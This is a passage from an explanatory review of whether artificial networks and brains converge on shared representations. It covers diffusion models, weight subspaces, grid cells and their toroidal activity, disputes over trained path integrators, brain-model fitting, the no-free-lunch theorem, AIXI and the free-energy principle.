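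Kadkhodaie and Guth (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, ruled out memorisation more directly by training two networks on non-overlapping sets of images from the same collection. When the sets were large enough, the networks learned to remove noise in almost the same way. They must have learned something general about that kind of image, and they must share an inductive bias (a preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well).

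Zhang and colleagues tested two other kinds of image generator and did not find this agreement. They suggest that those generators fail to learn the true distribution of images. Another possible reason, at least for the generative adversarial network, is that its training rewards realistic pictures but does not specify which noise should produce which picture, so two equally good networks can pair noise with pictures differently. Sharing data is therefore not enough for networks to agree, and the task must also have few equally good solutions.

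Diffusion models agreed less when they had to fill in missing parts of a picture. Models of the same broad type still gave similar results, but U-Nets and transformers, the two main types, matched each other notably less well. The finding also covers only what the models produce, and two models can produce the same picture by different internal steps.

### Shared directions in the weights

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) looked for convergence in the weights themselves. A network's weights form a very long list of numbers, which training could in principle change in a vast number of independent directions. They report that networks of the same design use surprisingly few of these directions. They collected many networks trained for different tasks, calculated the average weights in each layer, and found the directions in which the networks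 differed most from the average. They could then approximately rebuild each network from the average and a small number of shared directions.

Their largest collections were about 500 vision transformers and 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B. An adapter is a small set of changes that adjusts a model for a particular task. For the vision transformers, they used 16 directions in each layer. They rebuilt five other models that they had not used to find the directions, and average accuracy fell only from 91.3 to 87.8 per cent.

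The adapters all modify the same original model, which may be why they share directions. Kaushik and colleagues point out that an adapter's changes are mostly not aligned with the original weights, but those weights still affect which changes are useful. Networks trained from scratch are a better test, but Kaushik and colleagues had far fewer of them. For nine such networks of one design, each trained on different data, the shared directions gave an average accuracy of 77.91 per cent, compared with 81.00 per cent for the original networks. This is striking given that the data were unrelated, although by their own measure nine networks are too few to find the directions reliably.

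Nobody has a way to make this comparison between networks of different designs, so the result cannot show that a transformer shares anything with another kind of network, let alone with a brain. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that the design may matter more than the data or the task, and that gradient descent's preference for smooth solutions may also contribute.

### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that have the same output but very different internal representations. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every position produces a whole picture, in this case a skull. The researchers could also display each neuron's activation at every position as a picture, and see how the network builds up the skull.

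The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. The site then made small random changes to the networks behind the chosen pictures. Visitors produced the skull this way without setting out to make one. For the second network, Kumar and colleagues gave the same design random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull, which it did almost perfectly.

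In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight opens or closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. The trained network becomes symmetrical only in its final layer, and changing its weights distorts the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call this representation fractured, because the network encodes one idea, the shape of half a skull, in separate pieces, and entangled, because the pieces interfere with one another.

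Kumar and colleagues looked at combinations of neurons and changed the weights in random directions, in case the trained network was just as orderly along directions that do not line up with single neurons. The trained network still looked disordered, while the bred one still produced recognisable variations.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. GPT-3, from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but it got the same sum wrong in all three attempts when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests it had no single procedure for adding. They accept that such errors are harder to find in newer models.

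The skull example is compatible with the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts convergence only for networks that have to do many tasks. A network that draws one picture has little need to learn about skulls in general. Kumar and colleagues also call their example a toy. But it shows that matching outputs, such as those of the diffusion models, are weak evidence of matching internal representations. It also shows that how a network learns can greatly affect its representations, since both networks had the same design and drew the same picture.

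### Shared data, shared training or a shared world?

Almost all the networks that appear to converge were trained by gradient descent, on data that people produced and that came from the same world. Any of these three shared features could explain the similarity, and the evidence so far only partly distinguishes between these explanations.

As a network with random weights gets wider, the similarity between its representations of two inputs settles near a fixed value, much as the share of heads does over many coin tosses. Simon and colleagues point out that such networks therefore come to resemble one another without any training. However, this argument requires both networks to receive the same input, so it cannot explain why a language model's representations of captions would resemble a vision model's representations of pictures.

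The source of the data explains that result better. The captions describe what the pictures show, and more detailed captions improved the match. But both also reflect human habits. Both kinds of model may place dogs and cats close together because the animals are alike, or because people keep both as pets, photograph them on sofas and write about them together. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that researchers often design the models themselves to imitate people. They also note that robotics, which has less data and less variety, has not shown the same convergence.

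Some regularities in data do not depend on people's interests. Simon and colleagues mention that many classes of images and sounds have similar statistics, including structure that repeats at different scales. A network that learns these regularities has learned something about the world, or at least about how light and sound carry information from it. The edge detectors found in many vision systems probably reflect such regularities. Word frequencies also follow a common pattern across languages, but people produce language, so that pattern may reflect them as much as the world.

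Convergence does fairly well on some of the tests for a general principle. The Aristotelian version is compact, and it passed a test it could have failed, the correction that removed most of the trend in overall arrangement. It also held in a new case, when Gröger and colleagues compared language models with models trained on video and found that the more capable video models again shared more neighbours with better language models. But nobody has shown that it holds beyond the things that people film, photograph and describe. For now, it is safer to call it a regularity in how networks learn from human data than a principle of intelligence.

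Researchers could test this by training vision models on footage that nobody chose, such as video from cameras fixed to drifting buoys or wild animals, and comparing them with language models on the same test pictures. If the number of shared neighbours still rose as the vision models improved, human choices about what to film could not be the main explanation. Training on the same footage with a rule other than gradient descent would show how much of the agreement depends on how the networks learn.

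## Do brains and artificial networks arrive at the same solutions?

Comparing a network with a brain is a harder test of convergence than comparing two networks, because brains evolved and may not learn by gradient descent. The most debated comparison concerns how animals keep track of their location.

### Grid cells

An animal that walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north is 5 metres from where it started. It can head straight back without landmarks if it keeps a running total of its own movements, which researchers call path integration. Place cells, in a brain region called the hippocampus, each fire when the animal is in one or a few particular places. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, each fire in many places, which form a grid of equilateral triangles across the floor.

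*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews twenty years of attempts to explain this pattern. Grid cells are grouped into modules. Within a module, all the cells' patterns have the same spacing and orientation, but each is shifted relative to the others, so together they cover the floor. A rat has a handful of modules, each with its own spacing. Conjunctive cells also fire in a grid pattern, but mainly when the animal faces a particular direction.

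There is good evidence that grid cells serve path integration. In one experiment that Dorrell and Whittington describe, removing a type of receptor from this part of the brain in mice disrupted the grid cells but left other position-sensitive cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration.

### Why a grid becomes a doughnut

The joint activity of a module has the shape of a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A simpler case shows why. Imagine a rat in a corridor, and three cells that each fire most strongly every 60 centimetres, with their peaks 20 centimetres apart. If each cell's activity rises and falls as a smooth wave between 0 and 2, it looks like this:

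| Position (cm) | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row is the same as the first. If we treat the three activities as the coordinates of a point, the point traces a circle as the rat walks along the straight corridor, returning to its starting position every 60 centimetres.

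The pattern repeats in two directions across a floor, so the floor can be divided into tiles that each contain exactly one repeat. A rat that leaves a tile on the right produces the same activity as one that enters on the left, so those two edges are the same line in the space of activity. Joining them rolls the tile into a tube. The top and bottom edges also match, and joining the ends of the tube makes a torus.

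The same argument works for a hexagonal grid, except that the tile is a slanted diamond. *Hexagons all the way down* uses a standard formula that describes each cell as the sum of three waves:

$$g_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m=1}^{3}\cos\big(\mathbf{k}_m\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{p}_i)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the animal's position, $\mathbf{p}_i$ is one of the places where cell $i$ fires most, and $\mathbf{k}_m$ gives the direction and fineness of wave $m$. The directions are 60 degrees apart, so $\mathbf{k}_3 = \mathbf{k}_2 - \mathbf{k}_1$. If we know how far the animal is through the first two waves, we can work out the third by subtraction. Two angles are therefore enough to fix the activity of every cell in the module. Two angles also specify a point on a torus, one around the ring and one around the tube.

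At least while a rat walks on an open floor, the torus follows from the grid cells' shared spacing and orientation, so it is not a separate discovery from the grid. The torus is more informative if it persists when the grid is distorted or the rat is not moving.

### Recordings from rats that ran and slept

In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats and found six modules, each with between 66 and 189 grid cells. To identify the shape of each module's combined activity, they treated the activity at each moment as a point and imagined a ball growing around every point until the balls merged. As the balls grow, holes appear and disappear, and the holes that last longest reveal the shape. A torus has one connected piece, two separate loops and one enclosed cavity, whereas a sphere has a cavity but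 no lasting loops. All six modules matched a torus, with holes that lasted longer than any in 1,000 scrambled versions of the data.

The researchers then put the rats on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, which disturbed the regular grid patterns of individual cells. The torus remained, and cells that were close together on it in the open arena stayed close together. In five of the six modules, a cell's activity depended more closely on position on the torus than on the rat's position in the room. The torus also appeared in five modules while the rats were in REM sleep, the stage people associate with dreaming, and in four during deeper sleep. One module showed no torus in either stage, perhaps because the recording included only 72 of its cells.

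The theory of continuous attractor networks had predicted this. In such a network, the connections between neurons allow only certain patterns of joint activity, regardless of sensory input. Dorrell and Whittington explain how such a network could do path integration. Each grid cell excites conjunctive cells that share its pattern. Each conjunctive cell also prefers a particular direction, and it sends signals back to grid cells whose patterns are slightly shifted in that direction. When the animal moves east, the conjunctive cells that prefer east fire more and push the activity eastwards around the torus. Later recordings suggested that the connections between the two types of cell are shifted in this way.

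The torus seems robust, but its cause is not fully settled. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports it in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads held still, a one-dimensional task. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) argue that rhythms in the neurons' firing play a key part in making the torus appear in the data. If so, the shape reflects the timing of the spikes as well as where the cells fire.

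### Networks that learned to navigate

If grid cells are a good solution to path integration, an artificial network trained to do path integration might develop them too. The usual choice is a recurrent network, which feeds its own activations back into itself at every step:

$$g(t+1) = \sigma\big(W g(t) + I a(t) + b\big)$$

Here $g(t)$ is the list of activations at time $t$, $a(t)$ is the animal's latest movement, $W$ and $I$ are weights, $b$ is a list of biases and $\sigma$ is the rule that turns each total into an activation. The network receives a series of movements and must output the position they lead to.

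*Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (Cueva and Wei, 2018) found units with repeating patterns, though these often formed squares instead of hexagons. In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind reported grid-like units in a larger network that also learned to navigate to goals. Critics later argued that those patterns were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) explained mathematically when grids should appear, and found that preventing negative activations turned squares into hexagons. Real neurons have no negative firing rates either. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* later reported that the trained networks fitted neural recordings better than hand-designed models.

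It looked as if evolution and gradient descent had found the same solution, as a general principle of navigation would predict.

### Did the researchers build the grid in?

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested this by training more than 11,000 networks with different designs to track an imaginary animal in an arena 2.2 metres wide. A network passed if its average error was below 10 centimetres. The researchers counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored highly enough on a standard measure. Most networks learned to track position, but few had any grid-like units.

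Whether a network developed grids depended mostly on the form of its output. Grids did not appear in networks trained to output ordinary map coordinates, or in networks whose outputs imitated place cells with a simple bump of activity around one location. They appeared when each output had a bump surrounded by a ring of negative values, a shape that real place cells do not have.

The reason is that any such shape is a mixture of waves, from broad to fine, and the mixture changes when the ring is added. For a bump of width 1, the strength of a wave of fineness $k$ is $e^{-k^2/2}$. Subtracting a second bump, twice as wide, might change this to $e^{-k^2/2} - 0.8\,e^{-2k^2}$:

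| Fineness of wave, $k$ | Simple bump | Bump with a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The simple bump is strongest at $k = 0$, which is a uniform level with no pattern. The bump with a ring is strongest near $k = 0.9$, so a network that has to reproduce it gains most from units that repeat at the corresponding spacing. Choosing the ring therefore more or less ensures that the network develops a grid. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the width of the bump set the grid's spacing, and found that individual networks almost always developed one module, whereas rats have several.

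Even with the right kind of target, networks often formed no grids. Some of the earlier papers described one formula for the bump and ring, but their code used a slightly different one. Networks trained with the published formula formed no grids. When Schaeffer and colleagues searched the settings where the theory allowed grids, one run in 1,086 beat the code's version, and two others that differed only in their random starting values did not. Making the outputs more like real place cells, with several fields of various sizes, removed the grids without making the networks less accurate.

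In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), Sorscher and colleagues replied that grid cells appear exactly when their theory predicts. In response, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) concluded that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) also responded, repeating that networks almost never develop grid cells unless researchers build them in through a separate mechanism.

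Both sides accept that the choice of target determines whether most of these networks form grids, and Sorscher and colleagues can claim to understand why. But Schaeffer and colleagues have the better argument about convergence, because someone who had never heard of grid cells would have had no reason to give the outputs a ring. These experiments explained a pattern neuroscientists had already found, but probably would not have predicted it.

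### What a grid is good for

Dorrell and Whittington think the dispute has hidden much agreement about the purpose of grid cells. They argue that, contrary to a common view, the grid is not the most efficient way to store a position. The firing of every cell in a module repeats at the same distances, so if one cell's firing doesn't distinguish two places, the other cells' firing doesn't either. The code would usually be better if each cell fired at randomly scattered places.

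The grid's advantage is that it makes the position easy to update. Suppose an animal has twelve cells to mark positions along a track. If each cell marks one place, the animal can mark twelve places. If the cells are instead divided into modules of 3, 4 and 5 cells that repeat every 3, 4 and 5 steps, each of 60 positions has a different combination of active cells. Position 23, for example, is 2 in the first module, 3 in the second and 3 in the third, counting from 0. One step forward moves each module to its next cell, which gives 0, 0 and 4, the code for position 24. The same rule works everywhere on the track. Random combinations of the twelve cells could mark many more positions, but the animal would have to learn separately what follows each combination.

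Dorrell and Whittington calculated the best code for different requirements when neurons are scarce. A simple reader can only add up the cells' activities with fixed weights, while a flexible reader can respond to particular combinations:

| Requirement | Simple reader | Flexible reader |
|---|---|---|
| Store position | Place cells with one field | Cells with several scattered fields |
| Store position and update it from movement | One module of grid cells | Several modules of grid cells |

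When there are more neurons than positions, place cells are always best. This is a much better optimality explanation than "grids are efficient", because it states the problem and the limits, and changing either changes the answer. It also explains why so many trained networks had one module, since their training targets rewarded codes that a simple reader could use. Schaeffer, Khona and others later combined several of these requirements in a different kind of network, with a separate set of weights for each movement, and obtained several modules.

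So far, the explanation has not extended well to three dimensions. Most theories of this kind predict that when an animal moves in three dimensions, its grid cells should fire at locations that form a tightly packed three-dimensional lattice. Recordings from flying bats and climbing rats instead showed irregular firing locations, with at most some local order. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells may be a specialised system for two-dimensional space.

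A newer model avoids place-cell targets. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (Balasubramanian, 2026) describes a recurrent network trained to predict what an animal will sense next from its movements and earlier sensations, some of them hidden. Both grid cells and place cells appeared across 1,000 training configurations, and the balance between them depended on the amount of noise and hidden input. Without further training, the network also reproduced how grids break up in a maze of narrow corridors, the locally ordered patterns in bats, and the order in which young animals develop the two types of cell.

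This is the best reply so far to the objection that researchers build the grid into the target. But neuroscientists already knew about all of those effects, which makes them weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Balasubramanian says the model makes new, testable predictions.

### The same pattern by a different route

A network that forms a proper grid may still update its position differently from a brain. Dorrell and Whittington describe two groups who examined standard recurrent networks and found that units with striped patterns seemed to do the path integration. The networks could track position without their grid units. A later analysis explained this by showing that the networks split the problem into one-dimensional problems, which the striped units solve, and then assemble a grid from the stripes because the training target rewards one. In animals, the conjunctive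 cells appear to move the activity around the torus directly, and no one has yet reported that mechanism in a trained network.

In Marr's terms, the brain and these networks solve the same problem with the same representation but use different algorithms. Comparing only the shape of their activity would not reveal this difference.

### Waves, rewards and a second agent

Miolane gives the most ambitious interpretation of the torus, which she regards as evidence for universal laws of computation. In her talk with Webb, she reports that networks trained on path integration repeatedly produce the torus, even with different starting weights and designs, and that researchers have also seen it in mice, rats and, less clearly, monkeys and people. She finds the match significant because the same shape came from millions of years of evolution and from minutes of training.

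Her explanation is that both systems break space into waves, as a sound engineer breaks a recording into frequencies. The few strongest frequencies are enough for a good approximation, so the encoding is efficient. Waves also suit tracking position, because a given movement shifts each wave's phase by a fixed angle wherever the animal is. Networks that learn modular addition use waves for much the same reason.

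Dorrell and Whittington's results suggest that the first half of this explanation is not enough, because the best code would not be a grid if efficiency were the only goal. Miolane's networks also have to update their position, which may be why the waves are useful. The repeated appearance of the torus is also less impressive if the networks had targets that favour a grid.

Miolane reports a parallel that does not follow directly from the grid. When her laboratory put a reward at one location, more of the network's units came to represent that area, and the torus stretched. Place cells and grid cells in animals also reorganise around food.

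The pattern broke down when her laboratory added a second agent for the network to track. The torus "quite explodes", in her words, and she has no equation yet for what replaces it. *Not so griddy* (Redman, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) describes how they doubled the inputs and trained the network to produce the sum of the place-cell activity for both agents, modelled as bumps with rings. The network could follow both agents to within 10 centimetres on nearly half of the 5,000 routes tested. A network trained on one agent was off by about a metre when it had to follow two.

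The two-agent networks had weaker grids and stronger responses to the walls of the arena, and some of their units responded to where the agents were relative to each other. Redman and colleagues found no evidence of the kind of torus that an attractor network produces. In one-agent networks, removing the most grid-like units did more damage than removing random ones, which seems to conflict with the finding that such networks can manage without their grid cells. Removing the most grid-like units made much less difference in two-agent networks.

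The torus is specific to one task, and a modest change to that task removes it. That counts against treating the torus itself as a general principle, though a deeper law might still predict both the torus and whatever shape replaces it. When Redman and colleagues did their experiment, nobody had recorded from the entorhinal cortex of an animal tracking another animal, so their results were a prediction that the torus would disappear in such animals. If it persists, these networks are poor models of even the brain's best-understood circuit.

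### How to fit a network to a brain

Nobody knows of a pattern as distinctive as the grid for most of vision or language. Researchers therefore compare brains and networks statistically. They show the same pictures to an animal and a network, then predict each neuron's response to a picture $s$ from the network's activations:

$$\hat{r}(s) = \sum_j w_j\, a_j(s)$$

Here $a_j(s)$ is the activation of unit $j$, and regression finds the weights $w_j$ that best predict the recorded responses to some of the pictures. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses to the rest. Because neurons are noisy, even a perfect model would score less than 1, so researchers usually divide the score by an estimate of the highest possible score.

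Testing on new pictures stops a network from succeeding by memorising the old ones, but it does not show that the network is organised like the brain. If a neuron responds only to shape, a network with a unit for shape can predict its responses perfectly. So can a network with two units that each mix shape and colour, because regression can subtract one from the other to recover shape.

Networks with a greater variety of activity also have an advantage, because regression has more material to work with. One measure of this variety is the participation ratio,

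$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along each independent direction. If ten directions share the variation equally, the ratio is 10. If one direction has 90 per cent and the other nine share the rest, it is about 1.2.

Schaeffer and colleagues applied this to a puzzle about grid cells. Another team had reported that some navigation networks predicted activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did, even though such networks have few grid cells and only one module. Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks with higher participation ratios predicted the activity better, so the good fit may have come from the variety in the networks' activity rather than a real resemblance to the brain. They cautioned that a correlation across a few designs was not strong evidence.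 Two other groups then reported similar results for vision in monkeys and hearing in people.

### Do better networks match the brain better?

For some years, vision networks that were better at naming objects were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects. If this trend had continued, it would have suggested that brains and networks were approaching the same solution.

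This trend later reversed. In *Performance-Optimized Deep Neural Networks Are Evolving Into Worse Models of Inferotemporal Visual Cortex*, Drew Linsley and colleagues (2023) found that as networks became more accurate on a standard set of photographs, they got worse at predicting the activity of neurons in inferotemporal cortex. The more accurate networks relied on different parts of the picture from those that drove the neurons. Training networks to attend to the same parts as people improved their predictions. There may therefore be several good ways to recognise objects, and networks may move away from the one primates use as they become more accurate.

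Experiments on behaviour support the same conclusion. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object to judging networks by how well they predict responses to ordinary photographs. Shape, texture and background tend to go together in such photographs, so a network that relies on texture can predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape. Experiments that separate these features can reveal the difference. When shown a cat with an elephant's skin, people usually say "cat", while many networks of the time classified the image as an elephant. Newer networks have narrowed this gap.

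Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) looked for differences between networks and people without deciding in advance where they would be. They generated pictures and sounds that produced nearly the same activations in a network as a natural example did. If the network ignored the same details as people do, people should be able to recognise these pictures and sounds too. They could not recognise the ones generated from the later layers of most networks. Many of the pictures looked like noise, even though the network classified them correctly.

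Brains seem to share some of what artificial networks learn. In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation* (2025), Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner broke the activity of many vision networks into separate dimensions and measured how often each dimension appeared in networks with other designs and tasks. The dimensions that many networks shared best matched scans of human brains. Chen and Bonner could reduce a network to fewer than ten of these dimensions with little effect on its similarity to the brain.

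This result helps explain the others. Networks and brains may share a small core of features, which could come mainly from the structure of natural images, as edge detectors probably do. Each then adds its own features. A general principle might explain the core but not the features specific to each system. However, the core explains only the brain activity that scans can detect, and these average over a very large number of neurons.

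### The same problem with language

Researchers fit language models to brain recordings in the same way, using sentences instead of pictures. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models with recordings from people who were reading or listening. The best models predicted nearly all of the predictable variation in some of the data, and models that were better at guessing the next word tended to fit the recordings better. Schrimpf's team took this as evidence that the brain's language system is also built for prediction.

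In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues (2024) re-examined the same kind of data. Brain activity changes slowly, so two measurements taken a few seconds apart are similar whatever the person is reading. If researchers choose their test sentences at random, many come from the same passages as the sentences used to fit the model. A model can then predict brain activity well just by encoding which sentences were close together in time. Feghhi and colleagues built a trivial model that did only this, and it outperformed the language models. With a fairer choice of test sentences, simple properties such as sentence length accounted for much of the language models' remaining predictive success, especially in untrained models.

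A high score can therefore result from how researchers split the data, even when it looks like strong evidence that brains and language models share a solution. The two may still have something in common.

### A stricter comparison

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes a clearer standard. Alan Turing suggested judging a machine by whether people could tell its conversation from a person's. The new test also requires that what happens inside a network differ from what happens inside a brain no more than one brain differs from another.

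The choice of target changes what counts as a good score. Suppose an ideal model could reach a correlation of 0.9 with a monkey's neurons, while recordings from one monkey predict another's with a correlation of only 0.6. A network that reaches 0.54 has achieved 60 per cent of the first target and 90 per cent of the second. Feather and colleagues report that networks reach about 90 per cent of the similarity between individuals on common tests of monkey, mouse and human vision. Those tests now do little to distinguish good models from better ones. The best networks still fall well short on recordings from monkey dorsomedial frontal cortex and on scans of people listening to sounds. They are also worse than people at some visual tasks, such as predicting what will happen next in a moving scene.

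Networks also have to match behaviour, which rules out some models that would pass on neural data alone. Malhotra and Bowers argued that networks predict activity in inferotemporal cortex largely by responding to the backgrounds of pictures. Feather and colleagues reply that the neurons also respond to more than the object's category, so a faithful model should do the same.

The proposal has two weak points. A network passes partly by showing no statistically detectable difference from the animals, but many monkey studies use only two or three animals, which is too few to detect anything but a large difference. The result also depends on the measure of similarity, which Feather and colleagues let researchers choose, although they recommend the strictest one that suits the question.

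The entorhinal cortex shows why the choice of test matters. When compared by regression, navigation networks match a rodent's neural activity almost as well as another rodent's does. The same networks would fail a test that counted modules or looked for the conjunctive cells that move the activity around the torus.

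## Has any single principle been shown to cover all of intelligence?

Grid cells and edge detectors each help with one kind of task. Some theorists want a single principle behind every kind of intelligence. A theorem from the 1990s limits the form such a principle could take.

### Why no learner is best at everything

Suppose that a learner has studied some labelled pictures and must now label two new ones, each of which shows a cat or a dog. There are four possible pairs of right answers. The table shows how many pictures two different learners would get right in each case:

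| Right answers | Learner that guesses cat, cat | Learner that guesses cat, dog |
|---|---|---|
| cat, cat | 2 | 1 |
| cat, dog | 1 | 2 |
| dog, cat | 1 | 0 |
| dog, dog | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** |

On average, both learners get one of the two answers right, and so would any other learner. The training pictures make no difference, because they are compatible with all four pairs of answers. More generally, across all possible problems with two possible answers, every learner gets an average of 50 per cent of unseen cases right. Researchers call this a no-free-lunch theorem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, credit it to Wolpert and Schaffer.

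The no-free-lunch theorem treats every labelling as equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example that, under this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after 1,000 years of blue skies.

Goldblum and colleagues explain what is wrong with the assumption using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them in a loop. A list of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the list itself, since at most one such list in about 524,000 can be shortened by 20 bits. An average over all labellings is therefore almost entirely an average over random labels, which no learner could predict.

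Random labels can't be compressed, but Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in real data sets. They also rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays and clicks on adverts, into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still learned, and the researchers could prove limits on how badly they would do on new cases. GPT-3 was much more likely to produce number sequences that follow simple rules than complex ones, and even untrained GPT models had this bias.

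A single learner may therefore do well at many real problems if it favours simple answers and the world is simple enough. But the theorem rules out any principle that prescribes one way of learning for every possible world, so a useful principle has to include some claim about the world or about the learner's limits. Three ambitious proposals include different claims of this kind, but none has yet passed all four tests for a general principle.

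### An ideal agent that nobody can build

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards, such as a game, a maze or a job. They turn this definition into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

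Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. If there were only three environments, a generalist and a specialist might compare like this:

| Complexity of environment | Weight | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
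|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 bits | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | **0.213** | **0.001** |

The specialist resembles Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess superbly and could do nothing else.

The weights favour agents that expect the world to be simple. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests do the same. Someone who continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 gets a mark, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. Legg and Hutter also distinguish intelligence from luck. If a man offers you twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and you get each by saying yes, then by the thirteenth note yes is clearly the intelligent answer, even if he secretly plans to shoot anyone who accepts that one.

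The agent with the highest possible score on the universal intelligence measure is called AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, starts by giving simpler ones higher probability, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in. It then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly for the same reason.

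The length of a program also depends on the programming language, which is a less obvious problem. Changing the language changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount. This does little harm in pure prediction, where a learner that starts with odd expectations will see its mistakes and correct them, but an agent that chooses its own actions may never see them. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed languages in which one of the simplest worlds punishes the agent forever if it breaks a certain rule. An AIXI agent that starts with this belief obeys the rule as long as obedience brings some reward, so it never discovers that breaking the rule would go unpunished.

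The rule can be almost anything. If it produces correct predictions only a third of the time, AIXI will do worse than a coin toss. If the rule is to do nothing, there is a language in which doing nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter invented AIXI.

These languages are contrived, and Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines. But nobody has found a way to single out one language as the natural choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions another remedy, making the agent explore more than AIXI would. Leike and Hutter warn that one such agent has to try actions that it predicts will probably be very harmful or dangerous.

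The formula is short and applies to any agent, including a person. It sets a limit on intelligence, as Carnot's formula does on the efficiency of engines. Engineers can measure the two temperatures in Carnot's formula, but nobody can calculate AIXI's score to compare a brain or a network with it. The intelligence formula is also a definition, so no experiment can refute it, although people can reject it as a poor description of what they mean by intelligence.

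Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, argue in *From AGI to ASI* that training a large network to predict internet text is a limited approximation of AIXI's method of prediction, and that adding planning might turn such a network into a general agent. They also accept that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which does not tell engineers how to build a combustion engine. The theory identifies the best agent once someone has chosen a programming language, but engineers had to find the network design, training data and planning method in other ways.

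### Does the free-energy principle rule anything out?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that living systems perceive and act so as to minimise surprise. Surprise here means how improbable an animal's sensations are according to its own model of the world, so being out of water is very surprising for a fish. Surprise is often too hard to calculate, because it requires adding up every possible cause of a sensation. Friston's theory therefore uses free energy, which is never lower than surprise and is easier to work with. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, gives the formula:

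$$F = \sum_s q(s)\,\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)}$$

In this notation, $o$ is the observation, $s$ is a possible cause of it, and $q(s)$ is how strongly the animal believes in that cause. The term $p(o,s)$ is the model's probability that the cause and the observation occur together.

Suppose that a mouse hears the grass rustle. In its model, a cat is near 20 per cent of the time. The grass rustles 90 per cent of the time when there is a cat and 30 per cent of the time when there isn't. The overall probability of a rustle is 0.42, so the surprise is −ln 0.42, or 0.87. The free energy depends on what the mouse believes:

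| Belief that a cat is near | Free energy |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.98 |
| 43% | 0.87 |
| 60% | 0.93 |
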